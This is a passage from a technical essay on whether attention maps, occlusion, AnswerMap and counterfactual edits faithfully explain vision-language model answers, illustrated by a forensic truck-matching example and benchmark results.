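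Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that a model's actual attention weights are not meaningless just because other weights would produce the same answer, and that whether attention explains an answer depends on what one expects of an explanation. In the truck example, either the number plate or the dent might have been enough for a match. If the model used the dent, "because of the dent" is still a fair explanation.

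I don't expect this debate to have one answer for all models. A panel designer only needs to know whether a particular model's answers depend on the bright regions of its attention map, and an experiment can test that.

### Attention sinks

The worked example above is realistic for multimodal models. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied attention maps of models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B. As they expected, the word "banana" drew attention to the banana in the picture, but it also drew attention to some unrelated patches. In another picture, the same irrelevant patches were bright for both "knife" and "cup". When they removed such patches from the model's input to attention, the quality of its responses barely changed.

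Visual attention sinks are image patches that receive high attention although they carry little content relevant to the answer. Language models have attention sinks too, often at the marker for the beginning of the text or at a full stop. A likely reason is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is useful to an attention head, the weight has to go somewhere. Weight on a token with a tiny value vector barely changes the head's output.

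Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten recent models from four families in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They used questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marking each question's object. They counted an image patch as a sink if it lay outside this box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they held between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image in seven models, and at most 12% in the other three.

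Which group a model belongs to seems to depend largely on its language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and sinks receive 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. In the framework of Worring and colleagues, engineers can freely swap the models behind an agent, so an update that the investigator never notices could make the attention map much less informative.

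Zhang and colleagues also found that a patch becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the sink in the text. When they gave that key to eight randomly chosen patches, those patches took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. A patch can therefore be the brightest on the map regardless of what it depicts.

Four models had sinks and could attend to the whole text in every attention layer. In these models, sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention layer's output. When Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks by editing their keys, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The brightest patch in the attention map never lay on the object in question before the edit, but it did in 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model.

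The object had received the same amount of attention all along, but the brighter sinks had obscured it on the map. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image instead, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times and accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that brightness is not a reliable sign of importance, although Kang and colleagues report that redistributing sink attention in selected heads did improve performance.

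Erasing the sinks from a panel looks sensible for the four models above, but it would be a mistake for the three Gemma-4 models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited stretch of the preceding sequence, so the question often cannot reach the sink in the text, and image patches take over its role. These patches carry values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the models' output, so a panel that erased them would hide something the model uses.

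### Testing a map by deleting what it highlights

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test a map's faithfulness by changing the image and measuring how the model responds. In a *deletion test*, they remove the regions that the map ranks highest and see whether the answer changes. In an *insertion test*, they add those regions to a blank or blurred image and see whether the answer comes back.

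Liang and colleagues distinguish these tests from comparing a map with the outline of an object, which measures only plausibility.

A deletion test needs a control, because damaging any part of an image can change the answer. Researchers therefore also delete a random region of the same size. They may repeat the test with blurring instead of a flat grey rectangle, because the rectangle is unusual in a photograph and could itself change the answer.

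*Occlusion* makes a map by deletion. It covers one cell of a grid at a time, reruns the model, and colours each cell by how much the probability of the answer falls. It can miss evidence when another part of the image supports the same answer. Suppose the model gives "same truck" a probability of 0.90. Covering the company logo lowers it to 0.88, and covering the number plate lowers it to 0.87, so the map would show both as almost irrelevant. If covering both lowers the probability to 0.30, the match rested on the two together, which a map made one cell at a time cannot show.

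Testing every combination is impractical because there are more than four billion ways to choose 8 cells from a grid of 64. Gu and colleagues try random sets of regions, keep those that best support the answer, and draw new sets that resemble them. In a test about which objects a picture contains, applying a single mask found this way repaired 94% of the cases for one model and 96% for another. This kind of search suits the investigator better whenever a truck has several distinguishing marks.

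### AnswerMap

The KAUST team wanted a map that needs fewer queries than occlusion and does not use attention at all. AnswerMap asks the model about strips of the picture:

1. Cut the image into eight horizontal bands and eight vertical ones.
2. Show the model each band on its own and ask whether the thing in the user's query is present, yes or no.
3. Read the probability of "yes" from the model's output, as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" together.
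4. Give each of the 64 cells the product of the probabilities for its row and its column.

AnswerMap scores each cell by multiplying its row and column scores. If the third row scores 0.9 and the fifth column 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column that scores 0.1 gets 0.09. The whole map takes 16 queries, while occlusion needs 65 on the same grid. Occlusion measures whether a region is *necessary* when the rest of the picture is visible, while AnswerMap measures whether a row or column is *sufficient* by itself, so its score doesn't drop when other parts of the picture also support the answer.

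A variant makes one map from a grid of three bands each way and another from a grid of five, then multiplies the two maps. It also uses 16 queries in total. The wide bands give the model context and the narrower ones add precision. Very thin bands work badly because the model can no longer recognise what is in them.

#### The agreement test

The team asked each model to point at an object described by a phrase, then checked whether the map's values were high at that point. They scored this with AUC, here the probability that the cell containing the point has a higher value than a randomly chosen cell. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

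On 800 examples with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-4B, the eight-band map scored 0.82 and the combined map 0.85. Attention from the best layer scored 0.38, which is worse than chance. The team attributes the low score to sinks because the attention map hardly moved when the object was somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues support this explanation with an independent finding that, in the same model family at the same size, sinks held 73% of the attention within the image.

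The team also ran AnswerMap on a blank image while keeping the model's original point, and the score fell to exactly 0.5. With a different photograph, it fell to 0.475. The map therefore depends on the picture, not just on the wording of the query.

#### The deletion test

For this test the team used questions that the model had answered correctly. They greyed out the eight highest cells of each map, an eighth of the picture, and asked again. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and how they relate. The table gives the results for both tests on Qwen3-VL-4B:

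| Map | Agreement with the model's own point (AUC) | TextVQA answers changed by deletion | GQA answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, eight bands | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

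Relevance propagation, which traces an answer's score back through the model's layers, scored between attention and occlusion on the deletion test. Blurring the regions instead of greying them out gave nearly the same results on TextVQA.

Attention maps carry some information about what an answer depends on. On TextVQA, deleting the highlighted region changed more than twice as many answers as deleting a random one. But on GQA, it changed no more than deleting a random one did. An investigator who relied on these maps would usually be looking at regions that could be deleted without changing the answer.

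#### How far to trust the comparison

The KAUST team developed AnswerMap and designed both tests, so an independent replication would be valuable. Most of their analysis uses the 4B model. They repeated the main tests on three larger models, where the results were less one-sided. AnswerMap still clearly beat attention in the agreement test, but attention from the best layer scored 0.634 on Qwen3-VL-8B, well above chance. Occlusion nearly matched AnswerMap in the deletion test. On the 30B model, deleting the region it highlighted changed 45.0% of answers, compared with 45.8% for AnswerMap. AnswerMap's main advantage there is speed, at 1.25 seconds per map instead of 5.9.

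The KAUST team could have used a stronger attention baseline. Their "best" layer has a lower AUC than the last layer, so their selection procedure did not pick the layer with the best AUC. They also did not test a map with the sinks removed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B, removing the sinks raised the share of images where the brightest patch was on the object from 0% to 41%. A map without sinks might do much better in both of the KAUST team's tests, though it could still fail the deletion test.

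I also give the agreement test less weight than the deletion test. AnswerMap uses the question "is it in this strip?" and the comparison asks the model to point to the object, so both test location. A model may locate the truck correctly and still base its match on something else. The deletion test is closer to what the investigator wants to know, because it checks whether the answer changes.

Even then, deleting AnswerMap's region left almost half of the TextVQA answers unchanged. Some of these answers did not need the image, since they stayed the same when the team deleted all of it. Deleting AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image and 22.0% of those that did not. Where an answer needed the image but did not change, the evidence may have appeared in more than one place.

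#### What else the map can do

A map may help an expert even if it doesn't fully explain the answer. The KAUST team looked at 4,006 cases in which the model said an object was in a picture, and in 223 of them the object was not there. The map's highest value was lower for a false claim than for a true one 83% of the time, so a map with no clear peak could warn an expert to look more carefully.

They also gave the model a close-up of the region the map highlighted. This corrected half of its 42 wrong answers on a set of 500 questions. But a close-up of a random region corrected 38% of them, so much of the benefit came from giving the model any second look. Overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

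AnswerMap has two weaknesses that matter for the truck match. It identifies which rows and columns contain something, but not how they pair up, so if two trucks stand in opposite corners, the map also highlights the two empty corners. More seriously, the investigator's question compares two photographs, and no single strip of one photograph can show a match. She could use AnswerMap to find the truck, the logo or the dent, but to learn which of these the match depended on, she would still have to cover them up and rerun the comparison.

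### Where attention passes the test

Some researchers report much better results for attention. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) trained a model to break a question into smaller claims and return to the image for each one. A separate module, the visual grounder, uses attention to extract the relevant information from the image and passes it to the language model, which writes the next reasoning step.

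Zhu and colleagues masked the regions that this module attended to most and measured accuracy on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine details in images. Accuracy fell by 47.3 percentage points, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. By this test, the grounder's attention maps are highly informative about which regions the model's answers depend on.

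Zhu and colleagues trained this module to attend to useful places, so the result does not carry over to an ordinary model's attention maps. A correct answer earned the model an extra reward if the module's attention resembled a map from another vision-language model. This suggests that developers who want an informative map can build one into the system, but most panels will have to explain a model that somebody else trained without that goal.

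The questions also make the test easier to pass. If a question is about the colour of one small object, hiding that object will ruin the answer for any model that relies on the image. A box drawn by a person would probably pass the test just as well. A large drop shows that the answer needed the region, but not which feature of the region the model used. AnswerMap's deletion test has the same limit.

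Some evidence supports ordinary attention too. Hutchinson and colleagues say a deletion test confirmed that their chart maps, which combine all heads and layers, are faithful. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found that masking the top 30% of patches cut accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points in models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. However, the shape of the attention map did not predict whether an answer was right.

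One reason for these mixed results may be that faithfulness varies from one input to the next, even within one model. The KAUST team cites Xurui Song and colleagues (2026), who found this. In many of their cases, no single attended region was necessary for the answer, as one would expect when a truck has both a logo and a readable plate. An average score can therefore be misleading. If a method passes the deletion test on 60% of images, the investigator can't tell whether the match in front of her is among them unless the panel runs the test on that match.

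### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

Even an accurate map of where a model looked would not show whether its answer is right. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of vision-language models often focus on the correct evidence even when the model answers incorrectly. In such cases, the model fails to use the evidence it has found.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as animals with three legs, and asked it to count. The model's attention was often on the legs when it answered, but the count was still wrong. The researchers attribute this to memorised knowledge of what such things normally look like overriding what is in the picture.

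*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in models that explain their reasoning about differences between images. Sometimes the attention map covers the right region, but the text names the wrong attribute. At other times the model barely attends to the relevant region and guesses.

If an attention map is faithful, it could help with the second failure, because an expert can see that the important region is dark. It may make things worse with the first failure. Suppose the map highlights the dents on both trucks, and the model says the dents match when one is on the front door and the other on the rear. The investigator sees that the map highlights the places she would have checked, which may reassure her when she should be comparing the dents herself. In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes around suspicious areas made people agree with the advice faster, whether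 or not it was correct.

The map can still help locate relevant evidence. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that models answered more accurately when the researchers highlighted the evidence that the deep layers had focused on. Zhang and colleagues cropped the brightest region and showed it to the model again when the model became uncertain. On one model, crops from the original attention map missed the relevant object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops from the map without sinks.

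A panel could give the investigator the same crop at full resolution. This would save her a search, and she would judge the dents from the photographs themselves. If the map pointed to the wrong place, she would lose a few seconds, whereas reading the map as the reason for the match could lead her to accept a false match.

### When the model is behind an API

Attention maps require access to the model's attention weights, which commercial APIs rarely provide. Dong and Crisan could make maps for the four open models in their study, but they could only assess the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini.

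Occlusion and AnswerMap need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on closed models. The KAUST team ran AnswerMap on GPT-6-sol through its API, using a photograph of two trucks and the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank". The eight-band map took 16 calls and spread over both trucks, which stood in the same rows. Combining several grids took 58 calls and narrowed the map to the truck in the query.

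This requires an API that returns the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the API returns only text, occlusion still works but is coarser, because a drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.55 would not change the answer. If the API's answers to the same question vary, the panel also has to run each version several times to separate the effect of the covered region from chance.

For the truck match, the panel must run these tests on whichever component compared the trucks. If that was a specialised vehicle matcher, it is probably the part of the agent that takes the least compute to rerun, so the panel could cover the logo, the plate and the dent, separately and together, without repeating the rest of the analysis.

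## Can a counterfactual show what would have changed the output?

Covering the company logo shows the investigator whether the agent still finds a match without it. She may also want to know what the agent would have answered if the truck had carried another company's logo, or if one character on its number plate had been different. A counterfactual explanation answers such questions, and anyone who can run the model can check the answer.

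### The nearest input with a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. More generally, if a model *f* maps an input *x* to one outcome, the explanation is the input *x′* closest to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) is the other outcome. Which input is closest depends on the distance measure *d*(*x*, *x′*), which someone has to choose.

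Suppose a program flags a vehicle for follow-up when 2*a* + *b* exceeds 10, where *a* is the number of times the vehicle appeared near the scene and *b* is the number of hours it was parked nearby. A truck with four sightings and three hours parked scores 11, so the program flags it. The table compares four changes to these values. The last column divides each change by how much that quantity typically varies between vehicles, which is 1 sighting for *a* and 4 hours for *b*.

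| Change | New score | Flag cleared? | Plain distance | Distance in typical variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings from 4 to 3.5 | 10 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hours from 3 to 2 | 10 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sightings from 4 to 3.7 | 10.4 | No | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sightings from 4 to 1 | 5 | Yes | 3 | 3 |

By plain distance, the smallest single change is half a sighting fewer, so the panel would attribute the flag to the sightings. Measured in typical variations, the smallest change is one hour less, so the panel would attribute the same flag to the parking. Units also matter, because the plain distance for the second row would be 60 instead of 1 if the program recorded parking time in minutes. Straight-line distance gives a third explanation, because the shortest route to the threshold lowers sightings by 0.4 and hours by 0.2 together.

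Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (the median distance of people's values from the middle value) and adding up the results. This stops a feature from dominating because of its units and tends to give explanations that change only one or two features.

For a rule with two numbers, a little algebra finds the answer. For a neural network, a computer has to search. Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model fixed, adjust the input, and look for the *x′* that minimises

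λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*),

where *y′* is the output they want. The first term penalises missing that output and the second penalises moving far from the original. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*, and repeat the search from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck. The different runs often end at different inputs, which gives the user several explanations to compare.

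### Validity, minimality and realism

A counterfactual is *valid* if the model changes its output when given the changed input. Lowering the sightings to 3.7 fails this test. A counterfactual is *minimal* if no input closer to the original would also change the output. "With one sighting there would have been no flag" is true but not minimal, and it could leave the investigator believing that two or three sightings would still raise a flag.

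The closest entry by plain distance has a different fault, because it calls for 3.5 sightings, which no truck can have. If the search allows only whole numbers, the nearest choices are three sightings or two hours. Both are one unit away, so plain distance no longer favours either.

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they searched for the nearest input with an average prediction. An unscaled distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

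Realism matters even more for photographs. Changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a completely different label. These changes, called *adversarial perturbations*, fit the definition of a counterfactual very well because they change the output while staying extremely close to the original. But an investigator learns nothing about trucks from being told that thousands of pixels should each have been a shade lighter. Wachter and colleagues therefore hold that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original. In 2017, they did not think counterfactuals were ready for reliable use on images.

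### A fact about the model is not a fact about the world

With three sightings, the program would not have flagged the truck. This describes how the program behaves, but it doesn't show whether the truck had anything to do with the incident. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because they are a Capricorn. "If you were not a Capricorn, I would not trust you" may accurately describe that belief, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty.

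The gap becomes dangerous when people treat a counterfactual as advice. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) gives the example of a young, overweight patient whom a model rates as likely to develop diabetes. A counterfactual search could propose less physical activity, because it treats each feature as independent and needs only a lower risk score. The model might give the patient a lower score for exercising less, but no doctor would recommend doing so.

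Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignored causal links between features because one purpose of their explanations is to help people find mistakes in the data. If a refused applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and she earns £47,000, she has grounds to contest the decision without knowing anything about the model. Similarly, if the investigator learns that the agent would have rejected the match had photograph B been taken twenty minutes earlier, and she knows that the camera's clock is twenty minutes fast, she has a reason to reopen the match.

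A counterfactual also shows only some of what an output depends on. In the law school example, the explanations for both black students changed their race to white and raised their exam score, which shows that the prediction depended on race. The explanations for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to those predictions. Likewise, if the nearest counterfactual for the truck match changes the number plate, the investigator cannot conclude that the logo had no effect on the match.

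An investigator also has a different goal from a loan applicant, who mostly wants to know how to get a different decision next time. The investigator needs to know whether the result is correct, and a counterfactual helps her only if she can judge whether the model *should* have changed its answer at that point.

### Studies with people

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) is the study closest to her situation. Therapists and laypeople assessed how well stroke survivors moved, with help from an AI. Lee and Chew compared counterfactuals with explanations that pointed out the most important features, paying particular attention to overreliance on wrong outputs.

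Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a person finds with the share of their positive judgements that are correct. Therapists lost 8.6 points with feature explanations but only 2.8 with counterfactuals. Laypeople lost 18.0 points with feature explanations and 14.0 with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals thus reduced the loss by about two thirds for therapists and about a fifth for laypeople. Lee and Chew think counterfactuals could reduce overreliance on wrong outputs. Therapists benefited more, possibly because they know which changes in a movement should alter an assessment and can recognise when a model responds to the wrong ones.

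*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance through behaviour instead of questionnaires. It compared point counterfactuals, which give one changed value, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range. Only the interval form increased reliance significantly over a control group without explanations, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. A range probably shows more clearly where the model's threshold lies. But people can rely on a model more without relying on it more appropriately, so this result alone doesn't justify putting intervals in a panel.

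*Show Me How* tested counterfactuals delivered by an AI agent. A neural network predicted a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease, and a standard search algorithm found changes that would lower the predicted risk, limited to things a patient can influence. A chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo turned these changes into advice and answered follow-up questions. Users could also change a health measure on an interactive chart and see the new risk score.

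The 34 participants played the role of patients. In the set tasks, 32 found ways to reduce a sample patient's risk, and 30 worked out what a particular change would do. The 20 who had used conversational AI before scored about 19% higher than the 14 novices. About 65% of these experienced users checked the chatbot's recommendations against the charts, compared with about 29% of novices, who often just thanked the chatbot and moved on.

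Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices relied on the system too much, but they did not measure overreliance directly. They saw no hallucinated answers in the conversations, so they could not tell whether users would have noticed one. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without the agent.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A language model can state a counterfactual when asked, without running a search. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have led to a low rating, and the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have. This *self-generated counterfactual* is the model's prediction about its own behaviour, and it can be wrong.

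To test such predictions, Mayne and colleagues needed to know exactly where each model changed its answer. They built three small datasets that contained every permitted combination of a few features:

- *Income:* does a person of this age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 combinations)
- *House prices:* does a house with this area and these numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 combinations)
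- *Heart disease:* does a person of this age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936 combinations)

They tested every combination on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The answers revealed each model's *decision boundary*, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. They then asked the model for a counterfactual to each case and checked whether it crossed the boundary, and by how much. For this check, they used the model's answer from a separate conversation, because an earlier answer in the same conversation may influence the model to stay consistent with it.

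When Mayne and colleagues asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was far from minimal. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but on average they overshot the nearest valid change by 16% of the full span of the income data, 42% of the house data and 50% of the heart data. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 named the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors available. This house would get a different answer, but a buyer learns almost nothing from it about where the model's answer changes.

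When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often suggested changes too small to alter the output. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, validity was around 40%, although its valid counterfactuals now overshot by only 1% to 2%. Across all models and datasets, the share of counterfactuals that exactly matched a nearest valid one rose from 2.9% to only 14.9%.

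Mayne and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the failures. Rewording each request in 20 ways made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B's results, and neither did three other measures of distance. The model's decision boundary was also stable, as 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings of the income question. The models could also calculate the distances they needed, but they seem unable to predict their own answers.

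Neither more capable models nor models that reason at length before answering did clearly better. But all seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages may not apply to current models. The experiment is easy to repeat on whichever model a panel uses, as long as the task has few enough features to test every combination.

A panel can still use self-generated counterfactuals as suggestions to test. In the blood pressure example, it would run the model with a pressure of 110 in a new conversation. If the rating drops to low, the panel can try 122, about halfway back to 135, and keep halving the remaining gap. Five halvings would bring it within one unit of the threshold, assuming the rating changes only once between 110 and 135. The clinician would then see a tested result instead of the model's guess.

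### Making a counterfactual picture

A number such as a blood pressure is easy to change, but changing the logo on a truck in a photograph requires a new image. A generative image editor can make one from the original photograph and a written instruction. Many editors are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The instruction guides this process towards the requested change, and the original photograph guides it towards keeping everything else the same.

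The editor may regenerate the whole picture, including parts that should stay the same. It might sharpen the door, alter a reflection, or redraw a blurred number plate as a clear one with invented characters. If the model then changes its answer, the investigator cannot tell whether the new logo caused the change. *Inpainting* limits this risk by generating only a marked region and keeping the original pixels elsewhere, but it can still leave a visible edge or the wrong lighting inside that region.

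Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, check each edited picture automatically:

1. A language model reads the instruction and names the object to change.
2. A detector finds the object, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
3. The program lines up the two pictures and marks every pixel where the colour, edges or local structure changed noticeably.
4. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% outside it did.

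On 128 edits, this check agreed with one human annotator 90% of the time and with another 95%. The two annotators agreed with each other 87% of the time. The check is about as good as a person at judging whether an edit broadly did what it should.

The 30% threshold would not protect the investigator from small but important changes. If the number plate takes up 0.1% of the photograph, the editor could remove the dent from the door and also replace every character on the plate, and the share of changed pixels outside the door would remain far below 30%. A panel for comparing vehicles would need to check the plate and other identifying marks separately, and show her the original and edited pictures with all differences highlighted.

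### Testing the reasons that a model gives

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) introduced these edits to test explanations given in words. The method starts from the model's own explanation. If a model says it recognised a stop sign by its octagonal shape, an editor changes the shape, and the model answers the question again. The edit passes only if a language model judges that both the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited picture.

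The first version used 120 questions about everyday pictures that also require general knowledge to answer. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 would mean that every edit passed. The scores depend heavily on which language model extracts the reasons and judges the replies. With a different one, Gemini's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Changing the image editor made much less difference.

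Some edits in that version may also have changed too much. The instructions for the language model that planned the edits said to change only one element, but one of the examples in them turned a male firefighter into a woman and also replaced the fire hose with a cello. If the answer of the model being explained changes after such an edit, nobody can tell which change caused it.

The 2026 successor, EDCT-Bench, added the automatic check on edits and a better rule for unchanged answers. In 2025, Ding and colleagues expected that altering a feature the model's explanation described as decisive would change its output predictably. But if a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights shouldn't change the answer. The new rule accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer mentions the headlights.

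The benchmark has 300 questions: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about positions in three-dimensional space. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest of the six models, at 0.60, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six did worst on the spatial questions, where even Gemini scored only 0.43. One model had identified a tennis racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

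The automatic judge mostly agreed with people. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 88 of 100 edits, and the judge matched them on 83 of those 88. However, the scores still depended on which language model did the judging, and Gemini's fell from about 0.60 to 0.53 under another judge. The scores are therefore better evidence that the problem is common than that one model is slightly more faithful than another.

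Ding and colleagues count an explanation as failed when the model keeps citing strings that the edit removed. When the model responds sensibly to the edit, they conclude only that the test found no inconsistency, because the original explanation might still be unfaithful in a way this edit didn't expose. After a suitable test, a panel could report that "the answer did not depend on this feature alone", but it could not certify that the model's stated reasons are complete.

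### When the right answer changes too

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs no judge because it uses edits that change the correct answer. Its benchmark contains 687 pairs of images. The images in each pair share a question, but a small difference, such as an extra object in a group, gives them different correct answers. A program drew 515 of the pairs, and the other 172 are edited pictures from a set of visual maths problems.

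They report how often each model got both images right, and also its *collapse rate*, which is how often it gave the same answer to both images in pairs where it got at least one right. The table gives results for some of the 24 models. The last column shows how often a model stuck to its first answer when it saw the second image in the same conversation. That rate uses a somewhat different set of pairs, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

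| Model | Both images right | Collapse rate, separate conversations | Kept first answer, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 6.8% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 27.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% | 13.2% |

The best models of mid-2026 change their answers when the evidence changes far more reliably than GPT-4o did. But even Qwen3.6-Plus, which rarely repeated its answer when it saw the images separately, kept its first answer in 39% of cases within one conversation. If the investigator edits a photograph and asks the agent to look again in the same chat, an unchanged answer may reflect the agent's earlier answer rather than the edited image. The panel should therefore run the test in a new conversation.

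Zhu and colleagues also found that models collapsed most often when the edit was small. One changed character on a number plate is a very small edit, so a model might repeat its answer because it failed to read the character, or because it read the character but gave it no weight. The test cannot distinguish these causes, but in either case the investigator learns that this detail did not control the match.

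### How often does the answer change anyway?

Many models generate text partly at random, so the same question about the same photograph can get different answers. If the agent withdraws the match in three out of ten runs on the untouched photograph, a single withdrawal after an edit to the logo is weak evidence that the logo mattered. The panel has to account for how often the answer changes without an edit.

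As a related control, VisualFLIP tested five models on edits that changed the correct answer and on edits of the same size to irrelevant parts of the picture. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones, while GPT-5-mini did so after 81% and 40%. A changed answer is thus 48 times as likely after a relevant edit as after an irrelevant one for Qwen3.6-Plus, but only about twice as likely for GPT-5-mini. Seeing the answer change on screen would therefore be strong evidence about Qwen3.6-Plus but weak evidence about GPT-5-mini.

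After an irrelevant edit, the model's answer may change because the picture changed or because its answers vary between runs. Running the model several times on the unedited photograph measures the random variation, and comparing those results with results from the irrelevant edit shows how much the edit adds. Ding and colleagues ran their entire 2026 benchmark five times and found that the average score was fairly stable (0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.04). A stable average is useful for ranking models, but an investigator has to decide about one match, and the answer for that match can still change from run to run.

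A few runs are not enough to detect small differences. If ten runs on the unedited photograph all give the same answer, the true rate of change could still be as high as about one in four, at the 95% confidence level. A panel should therefore show the counts for the edited and unedited photographs side by side, instead of reporting only that the answer "changed".

### Outputs with more than two answers

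The definition by Wachter and colleagues works only if everyone can tell when an outcome is different. An agent may write "the trucks are probably the same" and, after an edit, "the trucks share several features". The wording has changed, but it is unclear whether the conclusion has. In a longer report, at least one sentence will differ on nearly every run.

The simplest remedy is to decide before the test which claim to compare. The panel could require the agent to end with "same truck", "different trucks" or "cannot tell", and compare only that answer. This works less well when the expert cares about the whole report, such as a route built from thirty sightings. She would have to decide which differences matter, such as whether the truck still passes the scene before midnight. Using a language model to compare the reports saves her time, but the results then depend on that model, as they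 did in explanation-driven testing.

The number of possible edits is a harder problem. Mayne and colleagues could find the nearest counterfactual because their datasets had at most 1,936 entries. A photograph allows far more edits than anyone could try, and an agent that took ten minutes per run would need about 13 days to test just 1,936 of them. A panel for images can realistically show only the smallest edit that changed the output *among those tested*, and it should list the other tested edits so that the investigator can suggest one missing from the list.

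### Editing the truck

For the truck match, the panel would need to rerun the component that compared the vehicles, and it could start with the features that the agent named in its rationale. It makes edited copies of photograph B, leaves photograph A alone, and asks for a new comparison 20 times for each version. These invented results show what the investigator might see:

| Photograph B | "Same truck" in 20 runs |
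|---|---|
| Unedited | 19 |
| Patch of road redrawn | 18 |
| Dent removed from door | 18 |
| One character on number plate changed | 17 |
| Logo replaced with another company's | 5 |

The differences between the first four rows are small enough to be due to chance. Replacing the logo has a large effect that neither chance nor the editing process explains, so the match depends heavily on the logo. This is a serious weakness because she knows that the company owns forty such trucks.

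The unchanged answers don't all mean the same thing. The agent may reasonably keep the match without the dent, because a garage could have repaired it between the two photographs. But two different plates are strong evidence of two different trucks, and the agent should at least have reported the conflict. It kept the match in 17 of 20 runs, which suggests that it would link two trucks from the same fleet even if their plates were clearly different.

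The test shows her that the agent's answer of "same truck" contains almost no information about the plates. The two trucks may well be the same, and the original plates may agree in every character. If she compares the plates at full size and they match, she has evidence that the agent's answer did not include.

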